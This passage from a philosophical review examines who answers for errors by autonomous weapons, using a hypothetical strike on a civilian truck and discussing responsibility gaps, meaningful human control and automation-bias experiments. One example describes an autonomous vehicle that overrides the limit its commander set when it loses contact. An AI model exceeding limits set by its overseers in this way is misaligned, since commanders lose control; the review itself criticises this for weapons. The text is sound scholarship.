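Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine in turn and dismisses each. Marcus Schulzke objected in 2013 that we should not expect any one of them to bear all the responsibility. He holds developers responsible to the extent that the weapon's conduct results from its hardware and software, and military and civilian officials responsible to the extent that they made that conduct possible or set its limits. Schulzke thinks commanders would be about as responsible for autonomous weapons as they already are for soldiers, because they have similar powers to restrict both.

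Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubt that responsibility can follow the chain of command in this way. A junior specialist may understand both the weapon and the place better than a senior officer does, and details tend to disappear as reports go up. An officer also answers for her subordinates' crimes only if she could have known about them and prevented them, and both are difficult with an unpredictable machine. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that an army could in principle prevent the loss of information. In the truck case, it could have done so by sending the commander the annex and the trial report.

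Miller (2025) relies on a theory of joint action. People act jointly when each does their part to bring about an end they all have, and relies on the others having it too. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging some distance away and suspects he is burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the man from above and confirms the suspicion, their commander gives the order, and the operator fires. None of them killed the man alone, but each is responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the death.

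Miller applies this to a case much like ours, in which an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and nobody has a chance to intervene. He holds that leaders who knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if they used it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In the journal article, he says there is "arguably" no moral gap. His policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) drops the "arguably" but allows that there may be a legal gap. He still wants to prohibit weapons that no human can override, so one can oppose these weapons without believing in a responsibility gap.

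The drone crew knew about one another and shared a goal. The people in the truck case were much less of a team. The engineers did not know where the army would fight, and the commander did not know about the desert images. They did share the general aim of destroying enemy armour with the munitions, and Miller counts joint omissions as well as joint acts. But they jointly failed to protect the driver only if each of them should have done something about the danger. Whether they should have depends on what each job required, and the theory of joint action cannot settle that.

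Even if each of them did fail, it is not obvious that anyone ends up with enough blame. Oimann rejects the view that blame is a fixed quantity, with each person's portion shrinking as more people share it. A simple example supports her. If ten people together push an occupied car over a cliff, each is guilty of killing the driver, not of a tenth of a killing. But all ten meant to do it. The faults in the truck case are smaller, and sharing them does not make them bigger. The official who left the annex unopened is guilty only of carelessness about paperwork, however many other people were careless too.

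Sharing responsibility is therefore a better reply to Matthias and Sparrow than to Danaher. It can show that several people deserve criticism, perhaps severe criticism in the case of the engineers and the commander, but it does not show that anyone deserves the punishment the driver's family may want.

Miller has a possible answer. He would base punishment largely on how serious the outcome was, and would punish commanders more than their subordinates. This requires accepting moral luck, the idea that luck can affect how much blame someone deserves. If a second army made all the same omissions but its twelve munitions happened to hit twelve tanks, its officers would be just as careless. Anyone who would punish the first group much more heavily has to explain why the passing truck justifies the difference.

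Under Luciano Floridi's proposal, which Taddeo and Blanchard discuss, everyone in the network that produced a harm is fully responsible for it, whether or not they were at fault, so that they all have a reason to take more care next time. This might work well as an incentive, but Floridi does not offer it as a way of distributing punishment. Used that way, it would treat an operator who had a few seconds to act the same as engineers who had months.

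A more promising idea in Miller's article is that institutions can create responsibilities for future cases by creating roles. If the army had appointed an officer to compare every weapon's training data and trials with the plan for its use, that officer would have had a clear duty to warn the commander. If the officer had then failed to give the warning, few people would say there was a gap in responsibility.

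### Living with the gap

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that autonomous robots do create responsibility gaps, but that we need not regard the gaps as a problem. A published reply rejects this compromise on the grounds that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, must by definition bother someone.

If a gap is by definition a case in which someone *ought* to be responsible, the reply is correct, and nobody can consistently call a gap unproblematic. But Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a robot did, and that this is acceptable. We would then have to ask what we lose when there is nobody to blame.

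Lauwaert and Oimann consider two things that might be lost when no one can be held responsible for a harm. Blame and punishment help to prevent the harm from happening again, and they show respect for the victim by affirming that the victim mattered and that the harm was a wrong. They argue that we can often achieve both without a culprit. A programmer can correct the software, which may be all that prevention requires, and a funeral affirms the worth of a dead soldier without accusing anyone. They claim only that these two reasons do not make the absence of a responsible person a moral tragedy, not that it never matters.

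Their point about prevention holds for faults inside the machine. An engineer could probably improve the classifier by adding farmland and recovery trucks to the training images. But the army and the company also failed to pass on what they knew, and no software update will correct that. People who expect to answer for such failures have a stronger reason to avoid them, which is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about gaps.

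The funeral example is less convincing. The driver's family will bury him whatever the army does. They may also want those who killed him to acknowledge what they did, and a funeral they organise themselves cannot provide that acknowledgement. An official who visits them, explains how the mistake happened and apologises would come closer to doing so, even if that official is not guilty of anything. Respect for the dead therefore seems to require that someone answer for the death, but not necessarily that anyone be punished.

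Patrick Taylor Smith defends a related view, that the gaps are not new. Commanders cannot foresee everything human soldiers do either, and wars have always produced deaths for which nobody answers. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the problem as peculiar to robots, but it does not show that adding more such deaths is acceptable. Smith's comparison would favour autonomous weapons if they replaced soldiers and the number of such civilian deaths fell, but it would count against them if armies used them for attacks they would not otherwise have made.

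The truck case gives little support to a tolerant view, because too many people in it could have done better. Suppose instead that the engineers had trained the classifier on farmland, the trials had included recovery trucks, and everyone up to the commander had read the results and limited the attack accordingly, but one munition still made a mistake that the tests had shown to be very rare. Most people would probably see the driver's death as they see a death from a shell that lands off target. They would expect the state to explain it and pay compensation, but they would not look for a criminal.

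### Agreeing to take the blame

Taddeo and Blanchard think that unpredictability defeats most attempts to assign blame after the fact. They start from the traditional view that a person is responsible for an effect only if she intended it, helped to cause it through her decision, foresaw it, understood its moral significance, and was free to choose otherwise. Nobody intended or foresaw the unexpected things a learning weapon does. They conclude that we should stop trying to attribute responsibility for these effects and instead ask people to accept it.

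One proposal for closing the gap is a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody wanted. They hope it will not, and they agree in advance to be morally responsible if it does. The agreement has to be voluntary and well informed, so no superior can order it and it does not come automatically with a rank. Whoever makes it also accepts any later praise or blame as a judgement on their own character, not just on their office.

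This last condition distinguishes the gambit from a 2015 proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens. They suggested that a person of high enough military or civilian standing could agree to be responsible for autonomous weapons as a condition of holding office. Taddeo and Blanchard fear that this would make responsibility nominal and produce scapegoats. They want armed forces to earn the agreement by buying systems whose workings people can interpret, testing how predictable those systems are, making sure that whoever decides on their use understands both the technology and the battlefield, and keeping records that auditors can follow.

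Even then they permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning those used without the aim of killing or permanently injuring anyone, such as systems for disabling equipment. Taking the gambit with a lethal weapon would risk other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked. Enemy soldiers may have given up that right, but only on the understanding that their opponents will kill them deliberately and under certain rules, not through a failed gamble. For lethal weapons, Taddeo and Blanchard therefore leave the gap open and conclude, like Sparrow, that nobody may use them.

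The obvious objection is that being willing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it. A mother who confesses to her son's crime and sincerely accepts the punishment still does not deserve it, and a judge who knew the truth would not sentence her.

Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the officer, unlike the mother, has done something, namely launch a weapon she knew to be unpredictable. But then her knowing choice makes the blame fair, and her agreement to accept it adds nothing. An officer who launched the same weapon but privately declined the gambit, refusing to accept any blame, would be just as responsible. This brings us back to Himmelreich's view that a commander answers for the risks she takes.

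People can agree to take on kinds of responsibility other than blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend does not, even though the default is not her fault. A minister or a general could guarantee a weapon in the same way, by promising to explain its mistakes, apologise for them and ensure that victims are compensated. Such a promise might settle who answers for the mistakes and who pays, but not who is to blame.

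None of the people in the truck case made such an agreement, and few could have. An informed gambit would have required someone to tell the commander and the operator about the desert images, and that warning might have prevented the attack. Taddeo and Blanchard would probably forbid the gambit anyway, since a munition that destroys armoured vehicles can be expected to kill the crews inside.

### Whom the public blames

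Two replies in Oimann's map of the debate fit none of these groups. Some authors hope that better records and more transparent software will reveal every link between cause and effect. Oimann answers that such a record can show who caused a harm but not who deserves blame for it. In the truck case, it might explain why the classifier assigned the wrong label, which would help the commander and the engineers account for the strike, but it would not settle whether the commander should have asked about the trials.

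Others propose to blame the machine. Daniel Tigard, for example, suggests we could punish it, in a sense, by restricting what it may do or rewriting the code that led to the harm. Sparrow would call these measures repairs, since he thinks only something that can suffer can be punished.

Many ordinary people are willing to make moral judgements about machines. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. In different versions, the decision was made by a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the artificial intelligence, and 51% about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80% thought the agent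 should launch, whether it was human or not. But they blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike. Malle and colleagues suggest that people more readily see a human pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command whose orders can justify the agent's actions.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested Danaher's idea more directly in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's aircraft, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible. They also blamed the humans who worked with it less than humans in similar cases without an autonomous system. This supports Danaher's claim that people go on looking for a culprit when philosophers say there is none. It also suggests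 that an army might escape criticism because the public is angry at the weapon, a danger Danaher did not stress.

A much larger survey measured support for these weapons rather than blame. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the answers of 9,000 people surveyed by Ipsos in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

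The fully autonomous system received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described a defensive system and did not mention civilians, so respondents might have been less supportive if asked about an attack like the one in the truck case.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection hardly predicted support for military AI in general (standardised coefficient −0.02, where 0 means no association), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (−0.17). A belief that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly (0.74). Opinions about autonomous weapons therefore seem to depend heavily on what people think of AI in general, which has little to do with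 whether anyone could answer for a mistake.

Such findings can confirm or refute the psychological claims in this debate, such as the claim that people want a culprit, on which Danaher's argument depends. An army can also learn from them that an apology and compensation may not satisfy a victim's family, or that the public will blame the wrong person. But we cannot infer from them who deserves blame, because people who blame a drone may be mistaken about what drones are, and people who excuse its commander may not have considered what she could have found out.

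At most, a widely shared judgement gives philosophers something to explain. If nearly everyone who understood the truck case blamed the engineers, philosophers whose theory implied that the engineers were blameless would need to show where the others had gone wrong. But readers of the case know only what its author tells them. Many might blame the operator if the story began with him looking at another screen, or the procurement official if it began with the unopened annex, even though the attack would be the same.

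## What control must people keep over the weapon?

Much of the dispute over responsibility gaps is about whether the people behind a weapon had enough control over it. Campaigners argue that if people can fairly answer only for what they control, we should work out how much control they need and refuse to use any weapon that leaves them with less. This amount is usually called "meaningful human control", which means enough control for people to direct the use of force and to be fairly held responsible for it.

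### Where the phrase came from

In 2012, the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires weapons reviews, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the group made the ban part of a broader demand that international law oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

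Richard Moyes, who runs the group, coined the phrase. His later co-author Heather Roff recalls in *Magnifying human confusion*, a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that he had in mind adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who planned and carried out the attack. She adds that in private he called it a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

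"Meaningful human control" succeeded as a slogan. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a blog post published by the ICRC, says that by 2018 both advocates and opponents of these weapons accepted that people should keep some control, although they had no agreed definition of it. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noticed that people were also leaving out the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

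In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second, which is the reason for the word "meaningful", is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without really understanding what is going on, does not have control in any substantial sense.

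### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The operator in the truck case is on the loop, because each munition attacks unless he stops it. If the army had put him in the loop instead, each munition would have needed his approval before attacking. That would have been safer in one respect, since a munition would not have attacked if he had missed the alert. But he did turn to the alert with a few seconds left, and he saw a large, blurred vehicle labelled "armoured vehicle". With the same information, he would probably have approved the attack.

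Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why a person's presence is not enough for control. Someone may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. They may have too little information or too few options, like a worker whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on. Even a person whose decision makes a difference may lack control if they cannot respond properly under pressure or do not understand what the system can and cannot do.

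Some authors also deny that a human in the loop is necessary. An article on the legal site Just Security gives the example of a fighter pilot who has meaningful control despite having only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy too far away to see. Roff points out that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a stone from a sling or a nuclear weapon. She thinks that insisting that a human pull the trigger could lead an army to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that would do less harm.

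These examples show that a person's control can end when they release the weapon, but not that their control was adequate until then. The pilot has at least picked out an enemy aircraft, whereas the commander in the truck case launched her munitions before anyone had picked out a vehicle.

Miller distinguishes selecting targets before a mission from selecting them during it, and describes a case in which people can safely leave the second task to a machine. A large squadron of aircraft attacks a warship at sea, with no civilians present. There are too many attackers for anyone to approve each shot, so the crew sets the ship's weapon to choose its own targets among them. Miller sees no moral need for a separate human judgement about each aircraft, but he insists that the crew must be able to shut the weapon down or take it over by hand, and that shutting it down must leave them no worse off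 than before they switched it on.

The warship's crew and the operator in the truck case are both on the loop, but the crew has far better control, so we need another way to describe the difference.

### Acting through a machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory from the philosophy of free will that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions.

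1. It responds to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would register it and, in a wide enough range of situations, lead the person to act on it.
2. It is the person's own. They have taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them accordingly.

A man with agoraphobia may see somebody in trouble outside, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. His decision-making does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly made the coin part of how they decide, so they cannot blame it for the result.

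Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, along with the engineers, officers, screens and procedures around it. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to this larger process and call them tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

A weapon system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. You are watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. You leave the room, rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him serving for the match, conclude that he is the champion and turn off the television. Play resumes and he does win.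 Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

For Nozick, a belief must follow the facts, as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. We can state the same test for the munition in the truck case:

1. if the vehicle below were enemy armour, the system would attack it; and
2. if the vehicle were anything else, the system would not attack it.

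Both statements must hold across the range of situations where people might use the munition, not just the one that arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

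The system must also track people's reasons as they change. If the commander learned that the enemy had left the farmland, her reason for attacking would be gone, and a system that tracked her reasons would stop the attack.

The commander wanted to destroy enemy armour and spare the farming families, so the attack on the truck fails the second part of the test. One error does not prove that the system fails the condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough reliability for the purpose. But they also write that a system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and this one fell well short of that. Nobody had measured the classifier's errors on farmland, and the trials had included no recovery trucks, so nobody could have shown that the system would tell a tank from a truck there. Even if all twelve munitions had hit tanks, the system would have failed the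 condition, because it would have been right by luck, like the tennis viewer.

People can supply the responsiveness that the software lacks. An operator with a sharper picture and more time might have noticed the truck's crane. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road closed to cyclists. Likewise, the munition might track its users' reasons well enough over an empty desert range. Because control depends on where a weapon is used, an army cannot certify a weapon as controllable once and for all.

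The condition is less clear about *whose* reasons count. Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what she wants, and that she is plainly guilty of an unlawful attack. On their account, people can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it badly. The same would be true of the Zaporizhzhia drone, and the missing antenna would not excuse its operators, if they wanted the gas station to burn and did not care who was standing there.

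This does not fit easily with the idea that a system must respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, which presumably include the reasons for sparing civilians, whatever the commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people who disagree about which norms a system should follow will also disagree about whether it meets the condition.

### Tracing

Imagine a weapon that reliably spares civilians, although nobody who built or uses it understands how, and nobody thinks its actions are their business. It meets the tracking condition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would compare it to a person acting under someone else's manipulation. They therefore add the tracing condition. Among the people who design or use the system, there must be at least one who

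- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold its effects against them.

The same person has to meet both requirements. The term "tracing" comes from cases like Hart's captain, in which we trace responsibility for a disaster back to an earlier choice. Here we may trace responsibility to a different person as well as to an earlier time.

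In the truck case, no one person had both kinds of understanding. The engineers knew about the desert images but did not know where the army would fight, and probably left that question to the army. The commander knew that she would have to answer for the attack, but not what the classifier had trouble with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost this situation. In their case, the programmers know a machine's limits and assume that commanders will take care of its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

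Whether the commander meets the condition depends on what "in a position to understand" means. She could have asked where the trials took place, and the army would have had to tell her that they took place in a desert, which was all she needed to know. If being able to ask is enough, she meets the condition and the gap disappears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more, since they say that poor training can prevent a commander from meeting the condition. But on their stricter reading, a failure of tracing does not prove that nobody is to blame, because somebody, possibly the commander herself, may be at fault for her ignorance.

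Their own example of an airline pilot supports the same conclusion. In an emergency, a collision-avoidance system may take over the aircraft in a split second. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he neglects this and later cannot do what he ought, he is responsible because of the earlier neglect. If he relied on a careless inspector, the inspector is responsible instead. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. By that standard, the company in the truck case did poorly, because a commander would have had to find a technical annex and work out for herself what a list of desert images implied about farmland.

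The main purpose of tracing is therefore to ensure that somebody is always able and motivated to prevent the harm, though it also helps find a culprit.

### From conditions to a design

An engineer cannot do much with an instruction to "track the relevant moral reasons". In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft looked for properties that people could build into a system. They found four, which they illustrate with self-driving cars and hiring software but which also apply to weapons.

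The system should have **a bounded operating domain**. Car makers specify the roads and weather in which their automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits to these technical ones, because a system can be capable of things it ought not to do. In the truck case, the company would have had to record that it had built and tested the classifier for deserts, and the software could have prevented the munitions from being armed anywhere else. The commander would then have discovered the problem while planning the attack. Moral limits are harder to program than geographic ones, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect them to remain blurred, so people still have to judge whether a case falls outside them.

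People and software also need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's limits. The operator's instructors had told him the system was reliable, and his screen showed a label with no sign that it might be wrong. He might have looked harder if the screen had also warned him about unfamiliar terrain. The software was built as if he could judge any picture within ten seconds, however many munitions he was watching.

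Then **responsibility must match ability and authority**. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier research on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. The operator had the authority to abort any of twelve attacks but much less ability to do so, because he could study only one picture at a time. The army could have given him fewer munitions or more time. It did neither, so it should at least not hold him responsible as if he could have watched all twelve.

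The rule works less well for the commander. She had full authority over the launch but lacked the knowledge to use it properly, and knowledge is part of ability. Applied mechanically, the rule would make her less responsible because she had not asked about the trials. It makes more sense as an instruction to the army than as a formula for assigning blame afterwards. The army should have given her that knowledge before supplying the munitions.

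Finally, there should be **explicit links** between what the system does and the people responsible. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should realise at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to find the decisions that led to a given outcome. This is stricter than the tracing condition, which requires only one suitable person. A single file containing the annex, the trial report and the commander's plan, with a name beside each decision, would have given an investigator most of what they needed to find those decisions. It might also have made the engineers think about who would read their annex.

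Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. A system can have each property to varying degrees, and they do not say how much of each is enough.

### Before the launch or at the moment of attack?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views of when people must exercise control. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell think a human operator must decide to start each attack, close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda thinks no operator need be involved at that stage if commanders have followed a proper procedure, such as NATO's, for choosing targets and weapons. In his view, following the procedure ensures that commanders use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and it is clear who is to blame if they ignore it.

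Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule can require generals to weigh many factors without ensuring that they are able to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

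Merel Ekelhof also looks beyond the operator. Ekelhof (2018) complained on the ICRC's blog that the debate was too narrow. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) examines how armed forces work in practice. Well before a planned strike, staff officers choose objectives, study possible targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. Control is spread over this whole process, and Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in it. The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a similar point with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. The public asks whether the operator had meaningful control, when it should also ask about the designers and the planner who brought the weapon into that area.

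This is surely an accurate description of armed forces, and it directs attention to the people who could have done the most for the truck driver. But the truck case also involved several stages. The tester, the procurement official and the commander each had some control, and each relied on somebody else's work. Control spread over many people can still be insufficient, which is why the tracing condition requires at least one person who can understand how the stages fit together.

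Roff and Moyes agree that control begins long before an attack. They divide it into three layers: the design, purchase and training that come before the fighting; the attacks themselves; and the procedures for holding people to account afterwards. They argue that control before and after the fighting cannot replace control over the attacks. The law requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, and Roff and Moyes infer that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level where the fighting takes place. In their view, a general's approval of the whole campaign would not meet this requirement, and a weapon may not move on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

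They fear that autonomy will otherwise broaden the meaning of "attack". If an army could treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a commander could approve them all with a single judgement, knowing almost nothing about any of them. Yet Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how large an attack may be. In the truck case, if the twelve munitions, the 25 square kilometres and the two hours make up one attack, the commander made her judgement when she ordered the launch. If each dive is a separate attack, only the operator could have judged it, and he had ten seconds to do so.

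Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), an Australian group, want to replace the phrase with the title of their paper, *Meaningful Human Command*. They take the term from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed that commanders give machines instructions in advance, much as patients tell doctors in advance which treatments they would accept. The group bases its version on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The group would treat capable machines the same way. They argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to jam and wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful.

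In the main example, a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7%. The vehicle tries to send a message but has no signal. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overriding purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves the decision once the message gets through.

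Hepworth and colleagues see this as the kind of initiative one would want from a human subordinate, and in a rescue it probably is. It is more worrying in a weapon. A commander who cannot intervene after launch controls a munition only through the limits she has set, and she loses that control if the munition may relax them when it loses its signal. Human subordinates sometimes exceed their orders too, but they can be court-martialled for it, and a munition cannot.

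The proposal also departs less from meaningful human control than it appears to. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which they find too restrictive. Roff insists that the term never meant this, and that it refers to the rules and processes people create to govern the use of force, including limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. By her definition, a commander who sets firm limits is already exercising meaningful human control.

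The remaining disagreement is about how long a human judgement stays valid. Control before launch is enough only while the facts behind the decision remain true. Somebody who fires a mortar relies on what they know about the next half-minute. The crew of Miller's warship can rely on what they know for longer, because civilians are unlikely to appear in the middle of a battle at sea. A landmine may explode decades after the person who laid it has forgotten where it is.

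The commander in the truck case relied on a recent report about a place where people were still living and working. Over two hours, farmers drive about and vehicles break down. She could have shortened the attack or restricted it to a smaller area with no families in it. Or she could have kept the larger area and made sure somebody could examine each target properly before the munition dived. Limits set beforehand and judgement at the moment of attack can partly substitute for each other, so an army that relaxes one needs more of the other.

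Neither option would have made up for the missing tests. Even in a ten-minute attack, the classifier could have mistaken a passing truck for a tank, and nobody knew how likely that was. The second option also assumes that an operator with enough time will notice the machine's mistakes, which is a question about human psychology that can't be settled by defining control.

### Is the term too vague to apply?

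Ekelhof writes of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". One source of confusion is the word "meaningful", which Miller points out may mean either that the control is effective or that the person exercising it acts morally. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon has meaningful control in the first sense but not the second. Another source of confusion is that control comes in degrees, so any line between enough and too little will look somewhat arbitrary.

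Roff and Moyes reply that critics make too much of the word "meaningful", which only indicates that governments still have to decide what kind of control they require. They say the decision should cover predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action and a chance to intervene; and accountability. They don't think requiring weapons to comply with existing law is enough, because the law's own terms, such as "attack", can be broadened in the same way.

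Some researchers would like a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score control over cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: how well the state understands the weapon (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). They then take a weighted average:

control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

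The weights are illustrative, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the pass mark, which rises with the probability that the target is civilian. At a probability of 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875. Suppose a weapon scores 1 on everything except override, where it scores 0.60 because the command to abort may not get through. Its total is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, so it passes, although people cannot count on being able to stop it. Nayak and colleagues notice this problem and say that one must also check each dimension separately. The total makes weapons easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide how much control is enough.

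Other areas of law also rely on vague standards. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" without defining it exactly, and nobody concludes that a surgeon who operates drunk might be acting reasonably. The truck case is nearly as clear, since no one involved knew both what the classifier could recognise and where the army was going to use it. A much harder case would be a munition that had passed its tests on farmland and flew for twenty minutes under an operator who was watching only two others. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that control was meaningful, and an army that wanted to use the munition would have a strong incentive to say it was. Rule-makers therefore need to set at least some limits in advance, such as the maximum flight time or the number of munitions per operator, even if the exact figures are partly arbitrary.

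## Can a human supervisor exercise that control in practice?

An operator who can stop a weapon adds to people's control over it only if he notices when it is about to make a mistake. Psychologists describe two ways such supervision fails: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it despite good evidence that it is right. The operator in the truck case may have shown automation bias when he let the attack go ahead, but with so few seconds left, a careful person might have done the same.

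### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task that a junior soldier might do. They had to look at the wings and tail of an aircraft in a picture and say whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten harder ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and respondents could keep or change their answer. Some respondents read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others read that testing was still under way.

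People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. How far they followed the algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

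Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. These respondents also had good reason to want help, because in practice rounds with no time limit they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and random guessing would average 2.5. An army would presumably use more skilled operators.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the picture against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because the AI was right in some of the trials. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following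 it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the other group. That figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and the AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, which comes to about 519 trials. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those trials, a cadet who rightly kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

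Military training may not explain the cadets' better results, because they differed from the civilians in other ways. They knew more about AI, took the survey three years later, and were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but they accept that they cannot prove what caused it.

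The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but the operator in the truck case had only his instructors' word for how well his system had been tested.

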